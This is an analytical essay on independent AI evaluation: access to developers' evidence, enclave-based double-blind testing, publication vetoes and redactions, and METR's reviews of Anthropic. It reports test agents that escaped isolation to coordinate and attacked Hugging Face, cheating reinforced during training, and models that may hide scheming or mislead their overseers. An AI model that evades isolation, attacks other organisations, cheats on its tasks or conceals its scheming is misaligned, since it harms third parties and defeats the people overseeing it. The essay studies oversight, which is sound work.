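Even generous access helps evaluators answer only the questions both sides have agreed to ask. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated found a way to communicate with one another, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

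The three spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits, rather than the two days originally planned. During the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators noted gaps, OpenAI invited them back and brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts. It also gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. To check that the transcripts were reasonably complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript where each was written. They concluded that their collection covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages.

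An evaluator can now receive more evidence than it can reliably review. The investigators could not have read all the material themselves, because many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), and a single million would take a person about fifty hours to read. They therefore had AI agents search the material and select passages for them to check, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model's analysis was deliberately misleading.

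The agreement with OpenAI listed seven questions, including which models took part, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, and whether they tried to conceal their actions. It did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or how OpenAI could correct it. The investigators also had no mandate to examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, or how good OpenAI's own investigation was.

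They also could not query the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it, encrypted it and withdrawn it from its own researchers. This was prudent, since the model had just attacked another company, but it left some questions open. Greenblatt suspected that the impossible difficulty of the agents' tasks mattered more than their involving hacking. MINT's research newsletter *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* explains that nobody could test this by giving the model an equally long and hopeless task that did not involve hacking.

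The exclusion of training is more serious. OpenAI published its own report on the same day. According to MINT, that report described increasing rates of complex cheating during a training run that contributed to the model, and said training had then reinforced the behaviour. METR had not seen the report before publication and had no mandate to confirm it, so the public has only the developer's account of where the behaviour came from. Leaving training out of a two-day visit was reasonable, but a detailed reconstruction of one attack gives people little evidence about whether the next model will have learned the same habits.

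### Assessing the training run

Apollo Research had proposed a way to investigate such questions the month before the two reports came out. Evaluators usually test a model at or near the end of training. Apollo, whose argument MINT summarises, worries that signs of scheming may appear partway through training and disappear before it ends. The model might have stopped scheming, or further training might have taught it to hide the signs. Evaluators could not tell which had happened by testing the final version.

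Apollo wants outside assessors to examine the training run at three levels of access. At the lowest level, they would test intermediate checkpoints. The developer could run a fixed set of tests for them, which protects its secrets but relies on its honesty, or let them query the checkpoints themselves and follow up on anything strange. The assessors would need to read large amounts of raw chain of thought. A competitor might learn something from it, so Apollo suggests that the assessors work on the developer's machines, with strict limits on how much data can leave.

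With deeper access, assessors would see the example answers and practice tasks used in training, the system that scored the model's attempts, and records of those attempts. Tests on checkpoints can show that a model behaves deceptively on tasks an assessor invented. The training records could show whether it also behaved deceptively on its practice tasks, where it may have been rewarded for deception many times.

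The deepest access covers the developer's own decisions. Assessors would review each change to the data or tasks during a training run, what staff had noticed beforehand, and how they responded. For example, engineers who see alarming chains of thought might add examples of more pleasant ones. Doing this once may be sensible, but doing it after every alarm could teach the model to produce reassuring text whatever it is doing, even though no single decision looks wrong.

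Some evidence suggests that checkpoints differ in ways that matter. Apollo studied several from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late checkpoint sided with the system that graded it, against what the developer wanted, 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier checkpoint. This result comes from one scenario in one run. It shows that behaviour changed during training, but not that the model schemed and then learned to hide it.

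Developers already do some of this internally. Anthropic checks practice tasks before training on them and monitors the training afterwards, but it has acknowledged that it had not measured how well this process works and had caught some bad tasks too late. Apollo argues that outsiders could bring experience from several companies and need not delay a release, because they would work during training. Apollo has a stake in this argument because it intends to do such assessments itself.

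Giving evaluators access to training data and methods is difficult because these are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Apollo suggests starting with an outdated training run, or with only the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave differently. Software may also help. EleutherAI, an AI research group, and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds tools for working with private data, have shown how outsiders can query a non-public training dataset without access to the model or sensitive data.

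### When the evaluator also has something to hide

Evaluators also have secrets, chiefly the questions in a held-out test, which they keep from both the developer and the public. For example, a model might respond safely to 70% of the 200 prompts in a safety test. If 50 of those prompts end up in its training data together with safe responses, the model may pass all 50 while doing no better on the other 150. Its score would then rise to 77.5%, although it would be no safer on anything outside the test. This can happen by accident, when prompts pass from a company's logs into its training data.

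An evaluator who tests a model over the internet sends every prompt to the developer. The developer can promise not to record the prompts, but the evaluator has to take that on trust. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) says that such promises and contracts have long protected outside tests at Google. If the developer instead gave the evaluator the model's weights, the developer would have to rely on a promise. According to MINT, a technical report on the problem, with thirty authors, said they knew of no case in which a developer had handed over the unprotected weights of a leading model to keep a test secret.

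In a simple version of this problem from mathematics, two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing how much they own. They could agree on a short program that compares two numbers and prints only the name of the richer person. Both can read the program beforehand, so they know it will reveal nothing else. They then need to run it on a computer that neither can tamper with or spy on.

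A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer, designed so that even the computer's owner cannot read its memory. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of exactly which software it is running. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, describes a prototype that uses such hardware to protect both the model and the test when the two sides do not trust each other. Anthropic and the UK institute had also tried the idea in 2024, using an old public model, GPT-2, and five rows of a public dataset in place of real secrets.

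### The Gemini pilot, step by step

In August 2026 Google DeepMind and several partners announced that they had run a double-blind evaluation of a commercial model using real held-out prompts. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the fastest and cheapest in its family. The evaluator was AVERI, a research institute that Miles Brundage leads. The prompts came from a reserve that the industry consortium MLCommons keeps for its AILuminate safety test. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that its PySyft software coordinated the submission, approval and running of each side's code.

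1. Google and AVERI submitted the code that they wanted the enclave to run, and each had to approve the other's.
2. The enclave, which was in Google's cloud, produced an attestation, so both could check that it had loaded the software they had approved.
3. Google supplied the model's weights and AVERI supplied the prompts, both in encrypted form.
4. The model answered the prompts inside the enclave. AVERI could not see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the answers.
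5. The answers went to AVERI, which alone could decrypt them. It graded them and gave Google a confidential report.

Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a separate evaluation, using its own private prompts to try to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

Approving the code was harder than in the millionaires' case, because the code was partly secret. Google did not want to reveal how it runs Gemini, and an evaluator may not want to reveal how it grades answers. The technical report's solution, as MINT describes it, is to break the code into very small pieces and hide only the sensitive ones. The hidden pieces may use only functions from an approved list, none of which can connect to a network. AVERI could then approve the hidden pieces without reading them, because it knew they could not send the prompts to Google.

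The pilot did not fully achieve this. Rebuilding Gemini entirely from openly available components was too much work, so AVERI knowingly accepted some proprietary Google code that it could neither inspect nor restrict.

Google also largely vouched for its own honesty, since it owned the model and the cloud, and its services signed and verified the attestation. Outsiders have checked how Google builds the enclave's operating system, but they cannot reproduce a particular build to confirm that it matches. Cheating would have meant undermining a security product that Google sells to other customers, which is some deterrent, but a government with secret questions about cyberattacks would probably want more assurance. The two sides could use hardware that belongs to neither of them, as in the 2024 trial on Microsoft's cloud, but the developer would then have to trust another company's machines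 with its weights.

The pilot also falls short of an audit in other ways. Flash-Lite fitted on a single graphics processor, but the largest models need many, and the technical report lists encrypted clusters as the next milestone. An enclave alone cannot show that customers get the same model the evaluator tested. Schnabl and colleagues want users to be able to verify this too. The pilot protected a test of prompts and answers, so it gave AVERI safer black-box access but no deeper access to the model.

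Speed was not much of a problem. According to the report, encryption takes up less than 5% of computing time, though that figure comes from Nvidia's measurements of its own chips. The parties spent more effort on legal agreements and on reviewing each other's code. *Auditor in a box*, an essay about similar tools, predicts that such work will be needed however good the hardware becomes, because two parties will still have to agree on what the tool should do and what happens when it is wrong.

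They also have to agree on who receives the results. Isaac and colleagues hope that the method will make AI systems more widely trusted, but the public learned only how the test worked, because the partners published no safety score for Gemini.

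## Who decides what is published

AVERI gave its report on Gemini only to Google. A confidential report can still lead a developer to fix a problem, but it gives nobody else a reason to trust the developer more. Outsiders benefit from an evaluation only if the evaluator is allowed to share its findings with them, and developers usually have some say in what it can share.

### Five powers over a report

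A developer with a publication veto can stop an evaluator's report from appearing, while a developer with only a redaction right can remove particular information from it. Suppose an evaluator finds that an unreleased model secretly damaged its users' code in 6 of 200 tasks. If the developer vetoes the report, customers will buy the model without hearing about the damage. If it redacts only the transcripts, readers still learn how often the problem occurred. If it also redacts the rate, they learn only that the model "sometimes" damaged code, which could mean 1 of the 200 tasks or 50 of them. A right to redact anything non-public can come close to a veto, because almost everything an evaluator learns about an unreleased model is non-public.

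The developer may also be able to delay the report. Delay is sensible if the report describes a weakness that criminals could exploit before the developer repairs it. But developers replace their models often, and a warning has little value once nobody uses the model.

Evaluators generally let the developer check a draft for factual errors. For example, the developer may know that two of six reported failures came from a fault in the test software. This check improves the report as long as the evaluator decides what counts as an error. If the developer must approve the report as accurate before it is published, it can in effect veto publication.

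A contract can also forbid the evaluator to mention that the developer has used any of these powers. If nobody tells them, readers have no reason to discount a report that the company's lawyers have cut, or to ask what happened to one that never came out.

### The terms evaluators work under

The contract extracts that OpenAI published in November 2025 give the company wide control. An assessor may publish research based on its work only if the use is non-commercial, gives away no confidential information without advance permission, and has OpenAI's written approval. OpenAI explains that it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the extracts do not restrict it to those grounds. The terms of the contract are themselves confidential, so an assessor needs permission even to tell readers that OpenAI could have stopped the report. (METR did tell readers this about its work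 on GPT-5.6 Sol, in a post that OpenAI approved.)

Some of this secrecy is temporary. One extract restricts the publication of results from any model that the public still cannot use on the planned publication date. An assessor who waits for the release may avoid that restriction, but would still need approval. The restriction also covers unreleased versions of a model, such as one without safeguards, which the developer may never release. Under another extract, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

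OpenAI accepted less control a year later, when it announced its first embedded evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to its November 2026 post *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A request for delay is easier to refuse than a contractual right to it, but an evaluator that hopes for access to the next model has a reason to agree.

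Anthropic changed its terms so recently that METR published two reports on the company sixteen days apart under different rules. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026, that Anthropic had the right to veto their review and to redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They had taken on the work before Anthropic announced its new terms on 15 October.

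Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out the terms under which a team of six from METR gets access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. The company says it wants to be accountable to the public but cannot publish everything, because some information would help malicious people and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its other evaluators, who include SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

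METR's own approach to this work, published on 14 October, lets developers redact information but prevents them from doing so unnoticed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information.

SecureBio has published the principles it follows in every assessment. They build on AEF-1, a standard it wrote with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators. By SecureBio's account, AEF-1 covers access, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, openness about methods and results, and the protection of sensitive information. SecureBio shows developers its reports before publication so that they can point out confidential business information, but developers cannot redact results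 to hide poor performance. SecureBio also withholds dangerous biological details, whatever the developer wants. When it removes something, it says whether the removal materially affects its conclusions.

SecureBio also publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's, so that nobody takes its findings out of context. But it promises this only for results "where public disclosure is appropriate", and its principles do not expressly rule out a veto. A developer also has to respect these principles only if it signs a contract that repeats them. A shared standard could help. A small evaluator that refuses bad terms may lose the work to a rival that accepts them, but a developer would have nowhere else to go if every competent evaluator refused.

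### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, shows how a redaction right works when the evidence is commercially valuable. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about fifteen employees. Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

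Anthropic gave METR figures that a developer would normally keep confidential. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list, which includes measurements from the main stages of training, the computing power devoted to each, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

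METR knew when each unreleased model had become available to most Anthropic employees, so it could put these models on the same timeline as the public ones. The unreleased models made it hard to argue that Anthropic had made one large jump and otherwise kept to its old pace. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could argue this.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success. The team was not unanimous, and METR wrote that it would not have been surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

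The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. After October 2025 the score rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). But the interval allows only for errors in measuring each model. When METR changed other assumptions, such as how difficulty varies among the benchmark tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR said this lower figure could be because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

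The cause of the speed-up is even harder to establish. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, and one researcher thought that hiring was the biggest. In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. Someone who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for a training run.

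### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information without METR's agreement. It kept METR's highest-level conclusions but removed, in METR's words, "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR gave readers a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of how much Anthropic's algorithms had improved, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

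This affects some of METR's conclusions more than others. Readers can argue about the benchmark trend because METR published its estimate along with the alternatives, but the trend alone is compatible with almost no acceleration or with nearly a tripling. METR's view that the true figure is around two also rests on evidence that the public cannot see, as does some of its reasoning about AI's share. The conclusion most affected is the one about bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. A government deciding how urgently to act would want to examine that finding, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

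Mowshowitz infers that METR had a stronger case than it was free to publish. That may be true, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them. The redacted evidence may therefore not all support the same conclusion.

Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

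The reason is plausible for detailed evidence. A rival that knew what was slowing down a leading developer, and which improvements had helped most, would have a better idea of where to spend its own money. There is also a safety argument against speeding up everyone else. It is less clear that every intermediate measure had to be removed, since a rounded figure or a range might have been useful to readers. But outsiders cannot judge whether a rounded figure would still have revealed too much, because only Anthropic and METR have seen the originals.

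Anthropic also limited the assessment without redacting anything. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped this part midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. A redaction right covers what an evaluator writes, so a developer that ends an inquiry early enough has nothing to redact. Readers know about the dropped part because METR disclosed it.

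### The parliamentary request

Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about the basis for the redactions in the report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), replied on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. White gave the same reason Anthropic had given METR, that the information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers.

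White openly accepted that the redactions made METR's conclusions hard for others to verify, and described this as a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. Anthropic broadly agreed with the conclusions, so it was not trying to hide an unwelcome result. But it was asking Parliament to accept the conclusions on the word of an evaluator that it had selected.

The argument about other developers is much stronger against publication than against a private reading by legislators, who do not train AI models. Committees publish much of the evidence they receive, but White did not offer more limited access as an alternative. Anthropic could have let a few members read the passages without keeping a copy. It could instead have asked Britain's AI Security Institute, whose work with the company White praised in the same letter, to confirm that the missing evidence supported METR's conclusions.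 Mowshowitz, who accepts the redactions as necessary for there to be a public report at all, wants the US Congress to subpoena the company.

### What a redaction statement tells readers

A redaction statement is an evaluator's public note on whether anything was redacted from its report and whether its conclusions depended on that material. METR's statement in November was alarming enough to prompt questions from Parliament. The previous May, its *Frontier Risk Report* on the exercise with four companies had included a reassuring statement that, except where the report noted otherwise, none of the companies had redacted any further information important to METR's conclusions.

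The companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only when it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. The companies removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR neither qualified its statement nor marked the gaps. METR admitted that deciding which redactions to mention was "a subjective judgment call". It may have made every such call correctly, but its conclusions in May were about the industry as a whole. A regulator or customer interested in one of the companies could have cared a great deal about a detail that made no difference to those conclusions.

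The May arrangement was better than many in another respect, because the companies could point out errors without being able to veto the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication, only to notify them, and made small corrections and additions in response to their comments.

Jurkovic and colleagues' October statement is more informative than the May statement, even though Anthropic had left their review intact. They told readers which powers the company held, that it had redacted nothing, and that during its review they had made only minor wording changes, clarifications and an improvement in method. If they had not listed the company's powers, a reader might have assumed that Anthropic had no power to interfere. METR's November assessment adds the kinds of information that were missing. Its companion, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's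 Risk Report* (2026), describes every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

Readers also need to be able to find the information. Sato's list of what was missing from the GPT-5 report appeared in a reply on an online forum, where few of the report's readers would have seen it.

### How vetoes distort the public record

A redaction statement is attached to a report, so it cannot help when a developer vetoes the whole report. For example, outside evaluators might complete 100 assessments in a year, 30 of which find a serious problem. If developers veto 15 of those 30 and nobody announces the vetoes, the public sees 85 reports, of which 15 (about 18%) find a serious problem, when the true share is 30%. The evaluators have written nothing false, and reading the reports more carefully would not reveal that the published share is too low.

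| Rule | What appears | Adverse reports that appear | What readers can work out about all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret vetoes | 85 reports | 15 | Nothing reliable; the adverse share looks like 18% |
| Disclosed vetoes | 85 reports and 15 notices of a veto | 15 | The adverse share is between 15% and 30% |
| Redaction but no veto | 100 reports, some with gaps | 30 | The adverse share is 30%, though some evidence is missing |

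If vetoes are disclosed, readers know that 15 reports are missing. The adverse share is 15% if all the missing reports were favourable and 30% if all were adverse. A reader who believed that five were favourable reports vetoed to protect real secrets, and that the other ten were adverse, would estimate 25%. Readers would also know which developers had used a veto and could ask them why. They still would not learn what was wrong with the models, so a veto is much worse for them than a redaction that leaves the conclusion in place.

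Delay can temporarily mislead readers in the same way. If evaluators finish the 100 assessments at an even pace over the year and developers hold back every adverse report for six months, by the end of the year the public will again have seen 85 reports, 15 of them adverse. The remaining 15 will come out eventually, perhaps after the developers have replaced the models.

### Why silence should count against a company

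Readers who know that a report is missing can draw a conclusion from that. The economist Paul Milgrom explained why in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), using the example of a seller who can withhold information about a product but cannot lie about it. The argument also applies to AI developers. Suppose their models have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each developer can either publish its score with proof or say nothing.

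1. If every developer is silent, readers assume that each model is average and credit it with 50.
2. Developers with scores above 50 would look better if they published, so they do.
3. Readers realise that the remaining silent developers have scores between 0 and 50, and now credit them with 25.
4. Developers with scores between 25 and 50 therefore publish too, which lowers the average of the silent group again.

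This continues until every developer with a score above 0 has something to gain by publishing. Readers should therefore assume that a developer that doesn't publish its score got a 0.

Real readers rarely judge so harshly, and the argument relies on strong assumptions, including that readers know the developer has a score to publish. If a developer can veto a report secretly, the argument fails because readers cannot tell whether the developer suppressed a bad report or was never assessed. If evaluators could disclose vetoes, developers would have less reason to use them, because blocking a mediocre report would make readers suspect that it was terrible.

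Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) drops another assumption, that publishing costs nothing. Publishing may, for example, help competitors. Suppose the cost to the developer is equivalent to losing 30 points. Developers who score below some threshold, *t*, will stay silent, and readers will credit them with their average score, *t*/2. A developer exactly at the threshold does equally well whether it publishes or not, so *t* − 30 = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 60.

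Now even a developer with an above-average score of 55 stays silent, because it would get 25 from publishing, after the cost, and 30 from silence. Silence still suggests a below-average score, since silent developers average 30 and all developers average 50, but it no longer implies a score near zero. With a cost of 10, only developers scoring below 20 stay silent, and they average 10. With a cost of 50 or more, nobody publishes, so readers learn nothing from silence.

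This gives developers a reason to exaggerate how much publication would harm them. If publication does no harm but readers believe it is as bad for a developer as losing 30 points, they will assume that any developer who stays silent scored 30. Every developer who scored below 30 can then hide its result, although the average score in this group is only 15. Developers can therefore use secrecy claims that nobody can check to hide bad results as well as to protect real secrets.

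Readers should judge a developer's silence by what it withholds. There is little reason to keep a safeguard's failure rate secret, so readers should be very suspicious if a developer refuses to publish it. Anthropic's redactions are different because publishing details about bottlenecks could plausibly do harm. It is also unclear which result the company would have wanted to hide. Rapid acceleration alarms people who worry about safety but may impress investors, and Anthropic let METR publish that conclusion anyway. The redactions alone are not a good reason to think the true pace is faster or slower than METR's estimate.

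An evaluator that grades companies has to decide whether to mark down those that disclose little. Buck of Redwood Research, writing on the forum LessWrong, points out that if the evaluator gives its best guess, a company that is doing unexpectedly badly gains by saying nothing. If the evaluator assumes the worst, companies have a reason to disclose, but the grade is no longer its best guess. AI Lab Watch, a project that rated developers, initially rated Google poorly on security because Google had disclosed little about it. Some people at Google DeepMind then found the ratings less credible. An evaluator could avoid part of this problem by giving its best guess and listing separately what the company refused to show, so that readers could apply their own penalty.

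### Publishing the evidence or trusting the evaluator

When a developer has a good reason to withhold evidence, an evaluator can still publish a judgement based on it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, thinks this should be a last resort. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Readers could then form their own judgements on difficult scientific questions instead of relying on the evaluator's, though they would still have to trust that the evaluator was not lying.

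Buck makes a similar distinction. An evaluator who reports that a model passed 40 of 50 tests is asking readers to believe a fact they may be unable to check. If the evaluator instead writes that things look fine, based on private facts, readers are being asked to accept an interpretation of evidence they have never seen. Buck calls this "evidence-laundering" but does not mean it as an insult.

Cotra gives three reasons for preferring published evidence. Developers find it legally and socially awkward to share details with competitors in private, so they learn about one another's safety work mainly from what is public. Outside scientists cannot contribute much without the details, and their incentives differ from those of company employees because they would suffer in a catastrophe but gain much less from faster progress. Published evidence also lets readers judge the evaluator, which matters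 because an evaluator who is careless or too friendly with the company can write a verdict that looks as authoritative as a good one.

For example, METR's November assessment included the lower estimate of 1.4, so a statistician who prefers it to 1.9 can explain why and perhaps persuade others. Outsiders cannot do the same with the evidence about bottlenecks. If METR misread that evidence, only Anthropic could notice, and Anthropic may have no reason to correct an error that suits it.

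But a rule that evaluators may rely only on publishable evidence would also leave the public knowing less. Under such a rule, METR would have had only a benchmark trend that supports almost any estimate of the speed-up between 1.1 and 2.9. Private access also lets evaluators compare a developer's public wording with its private account. In August, Anthropic publicly described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2", and Brinsa reports that after reading the private version, METR was able to reveal that the company's central estimate had been just under two.

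A less obvious drawback of relying on an evaluator's judgement is that the public may not learn how the companies compare. Buck observes that developers have more to lose by sharing private information if the evaluator will rank them. METR took care in its May report not to invite comparisons between the four companies on capabilities or safety. That may have helped it get the information, but customers and legislators could not find out which company was the least careful.

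Cotra accepts that evaluators cannot publish everything. In the Hugging Face investigation, she and her colleagues described their methods in an appendix but withheld their prompts and code. She still thinks a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as she can. Sharing enough to allow this was easier than it would have been at Anthropic, because the evidence concerned what some AI agents had done to another company, not how OpenAI trains its models. Her standard seems realistic for incidents, tests of safeguards and failure rates, where developers have a weaker case for secrecy. For research methods and the pace of progress, evaluators will probably have to ask readers for more trust. They can make it easier for readers to trust them by reporting disagreements within the team and how wrong they think they could be, as METR did.

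## How developers answer criticism

Evaluators may test an outdated version of a model or miss a safeguard, and often only the developer can notice the mistake. A right of reply lets the developer correct errors and answer the findings while the evaluator keeps control of the conclusions. In practice, a developer's comments on a draft usually include some that improve it and some that only soften its criticism, and readers of the finished report don't see these comments.

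### Three requests about a draft

Suppose an evaluator tries 120 times to get a model to explain how to make a toxic chemical, and succeeds 18 times. In its draft report, the evaluator writes that the safeguards failed 15% of the time and calls them inadequate.

The developer first asks for a correction. Its logs show that six of the successes came from a test account where someone had left the filter off. The evaluator checks the logs, drops those six attempts and reports 12 failures in 114, or 10.5%, a correction nobody should object to.

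The developer then asks the evaluator to mention another filter, which reads answers as the model writes them. The developer says it would have cut off nine of the 12 failures. This could matter a great deal, since it would leave only three failures in 114, or 2.6%. But the evaluator has not tested that filter, so it can either test it now or add the information as the developer's own claim. If the claim holds up, the evaluator may well change its verdict, with good reason.

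Finally, the developer asks the evaluator to change "inadequate" to "could be strengthened" but offers no new evidence. The evaluator should refuse, though the developer can still make its case in a published reply under its own name.

A developer's request to soften a verdict can be legitimate. If the evaluator had called the safeguards useless, the developer could fairly point out that they stopped 102 of 114 attempts. The test is whether the developer gives a reason that would persuade an evaluator who would never need the company's cooperation again.

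Even honest corrections from a developer can bias a report. A draft might contain ten errors, five that make the developer look worse than it is and five that make it look better. The developer has every reason to report the first five and little reason to look for the others. If the evaluator corrects only those five, its report will be too favourable. The evaluator could guard against this by asking someone else to recheck the numbers that the developer did not question.

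Sometimes the evaluator and the developer agree on a single text, so the developer's response isn't separate from the evaluation. For the evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off the version that Anthropic published with the model. METR disclosed this in a note at the top, but readers still can't tell which sentences METR would have written differently. A separate reply from Anthropic would have left METR's wording unchanged.

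### METR's review of the February risk report

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic considered the danger that AI models might automate research and development, and so advance weapons technology, or AI itself, faster than anyone could manage. It rated the risk of a catastrophe "very low" because Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, was far from able to do researchers' work on its own.

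Anthropic's automated tests gave only weak support for the claim that Opus 4.6 could not match an entry-level researcher. The model scored 0.613 on one test, and Anthropic had decided that only a score below 0.6 would rule out parity. The company therefore relied on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked whether they saw more than a 50% chance that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting software, and reported that none did.

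METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the risk. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so sixteen people would all have chosen it whether they each saw a 40% chance or no chance at all. Five of the staff had at first given a higher answer. Anthropic messaged those five, but not the colleagues whose answers implied less risk, and reported that the five had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to believe that Anthropic pressed them hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

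The wording may also have affected the answers, because a label above the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI helps them, even when the question is neutral. In a trial it ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had slowed them down by 19%.

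METR's other main objection, which a better survey would not have answered, was that Anthropic had asked about the wrong event. Progress might become dangerously fast without full automation, for example if AI ran every experiment and analysed every result while humans only chose the direction of research. Anthropic had also assumed, without arguing for it, that AI research was an early indicator for other fields, such as biology. METR thought this was probably correct but wanted to see the argument.

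METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed. This makes the criticism more serious than the shared conclusion suggests, because a developer deciding whether to release its next model won't have months of public use to rely on.

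METR's official review of Anthropic's risk report took about seven weeks. METR began on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and sent a draft on 14 April. On 27 April it delivered two versions of the review, one assessing the report as it stood and the other assuming that Anthropic would make two changes.

One of the five people whom Anthropic had contacted never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but METR objected to reporting a missing answer as a "no". An accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50%, some only after a follow-up, and that one did not directly answer. METR expected Anthropic to make this clear and to add the word "modest" to its description of the improvements in supporting software, because the survey had covered only modest improvements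 and the report made the result sound broader.

In the updated review, METR dropped those two criticisms and kept seven, four of which it classed as significant. Both changes would correct how Anthropic described the survey without making the survey more informative, and METR still judged the evidence inadequate. METR included no statement from Anthropic on the seven remaining points, so readers do not know whether the company accepted them, rejected them or planned to address them in its next report.

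METR helped by keeping both versions public and recommending the original. The update's summary reports no issues with Anthropic's presentation of the evidence, and the miscounted answer appears only in a footnote and an appendix. METR (2026) had used the same arrangement in March, when it reviewed an Anthropic report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. The weakness is that METR was reviewing promises. It said it would publish another review if the revised report differed in ways that affected its opinion, but readers have to compare the two editions of the risk report to find out exactly what Anthropic changed.

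### METR's review of the August risk report

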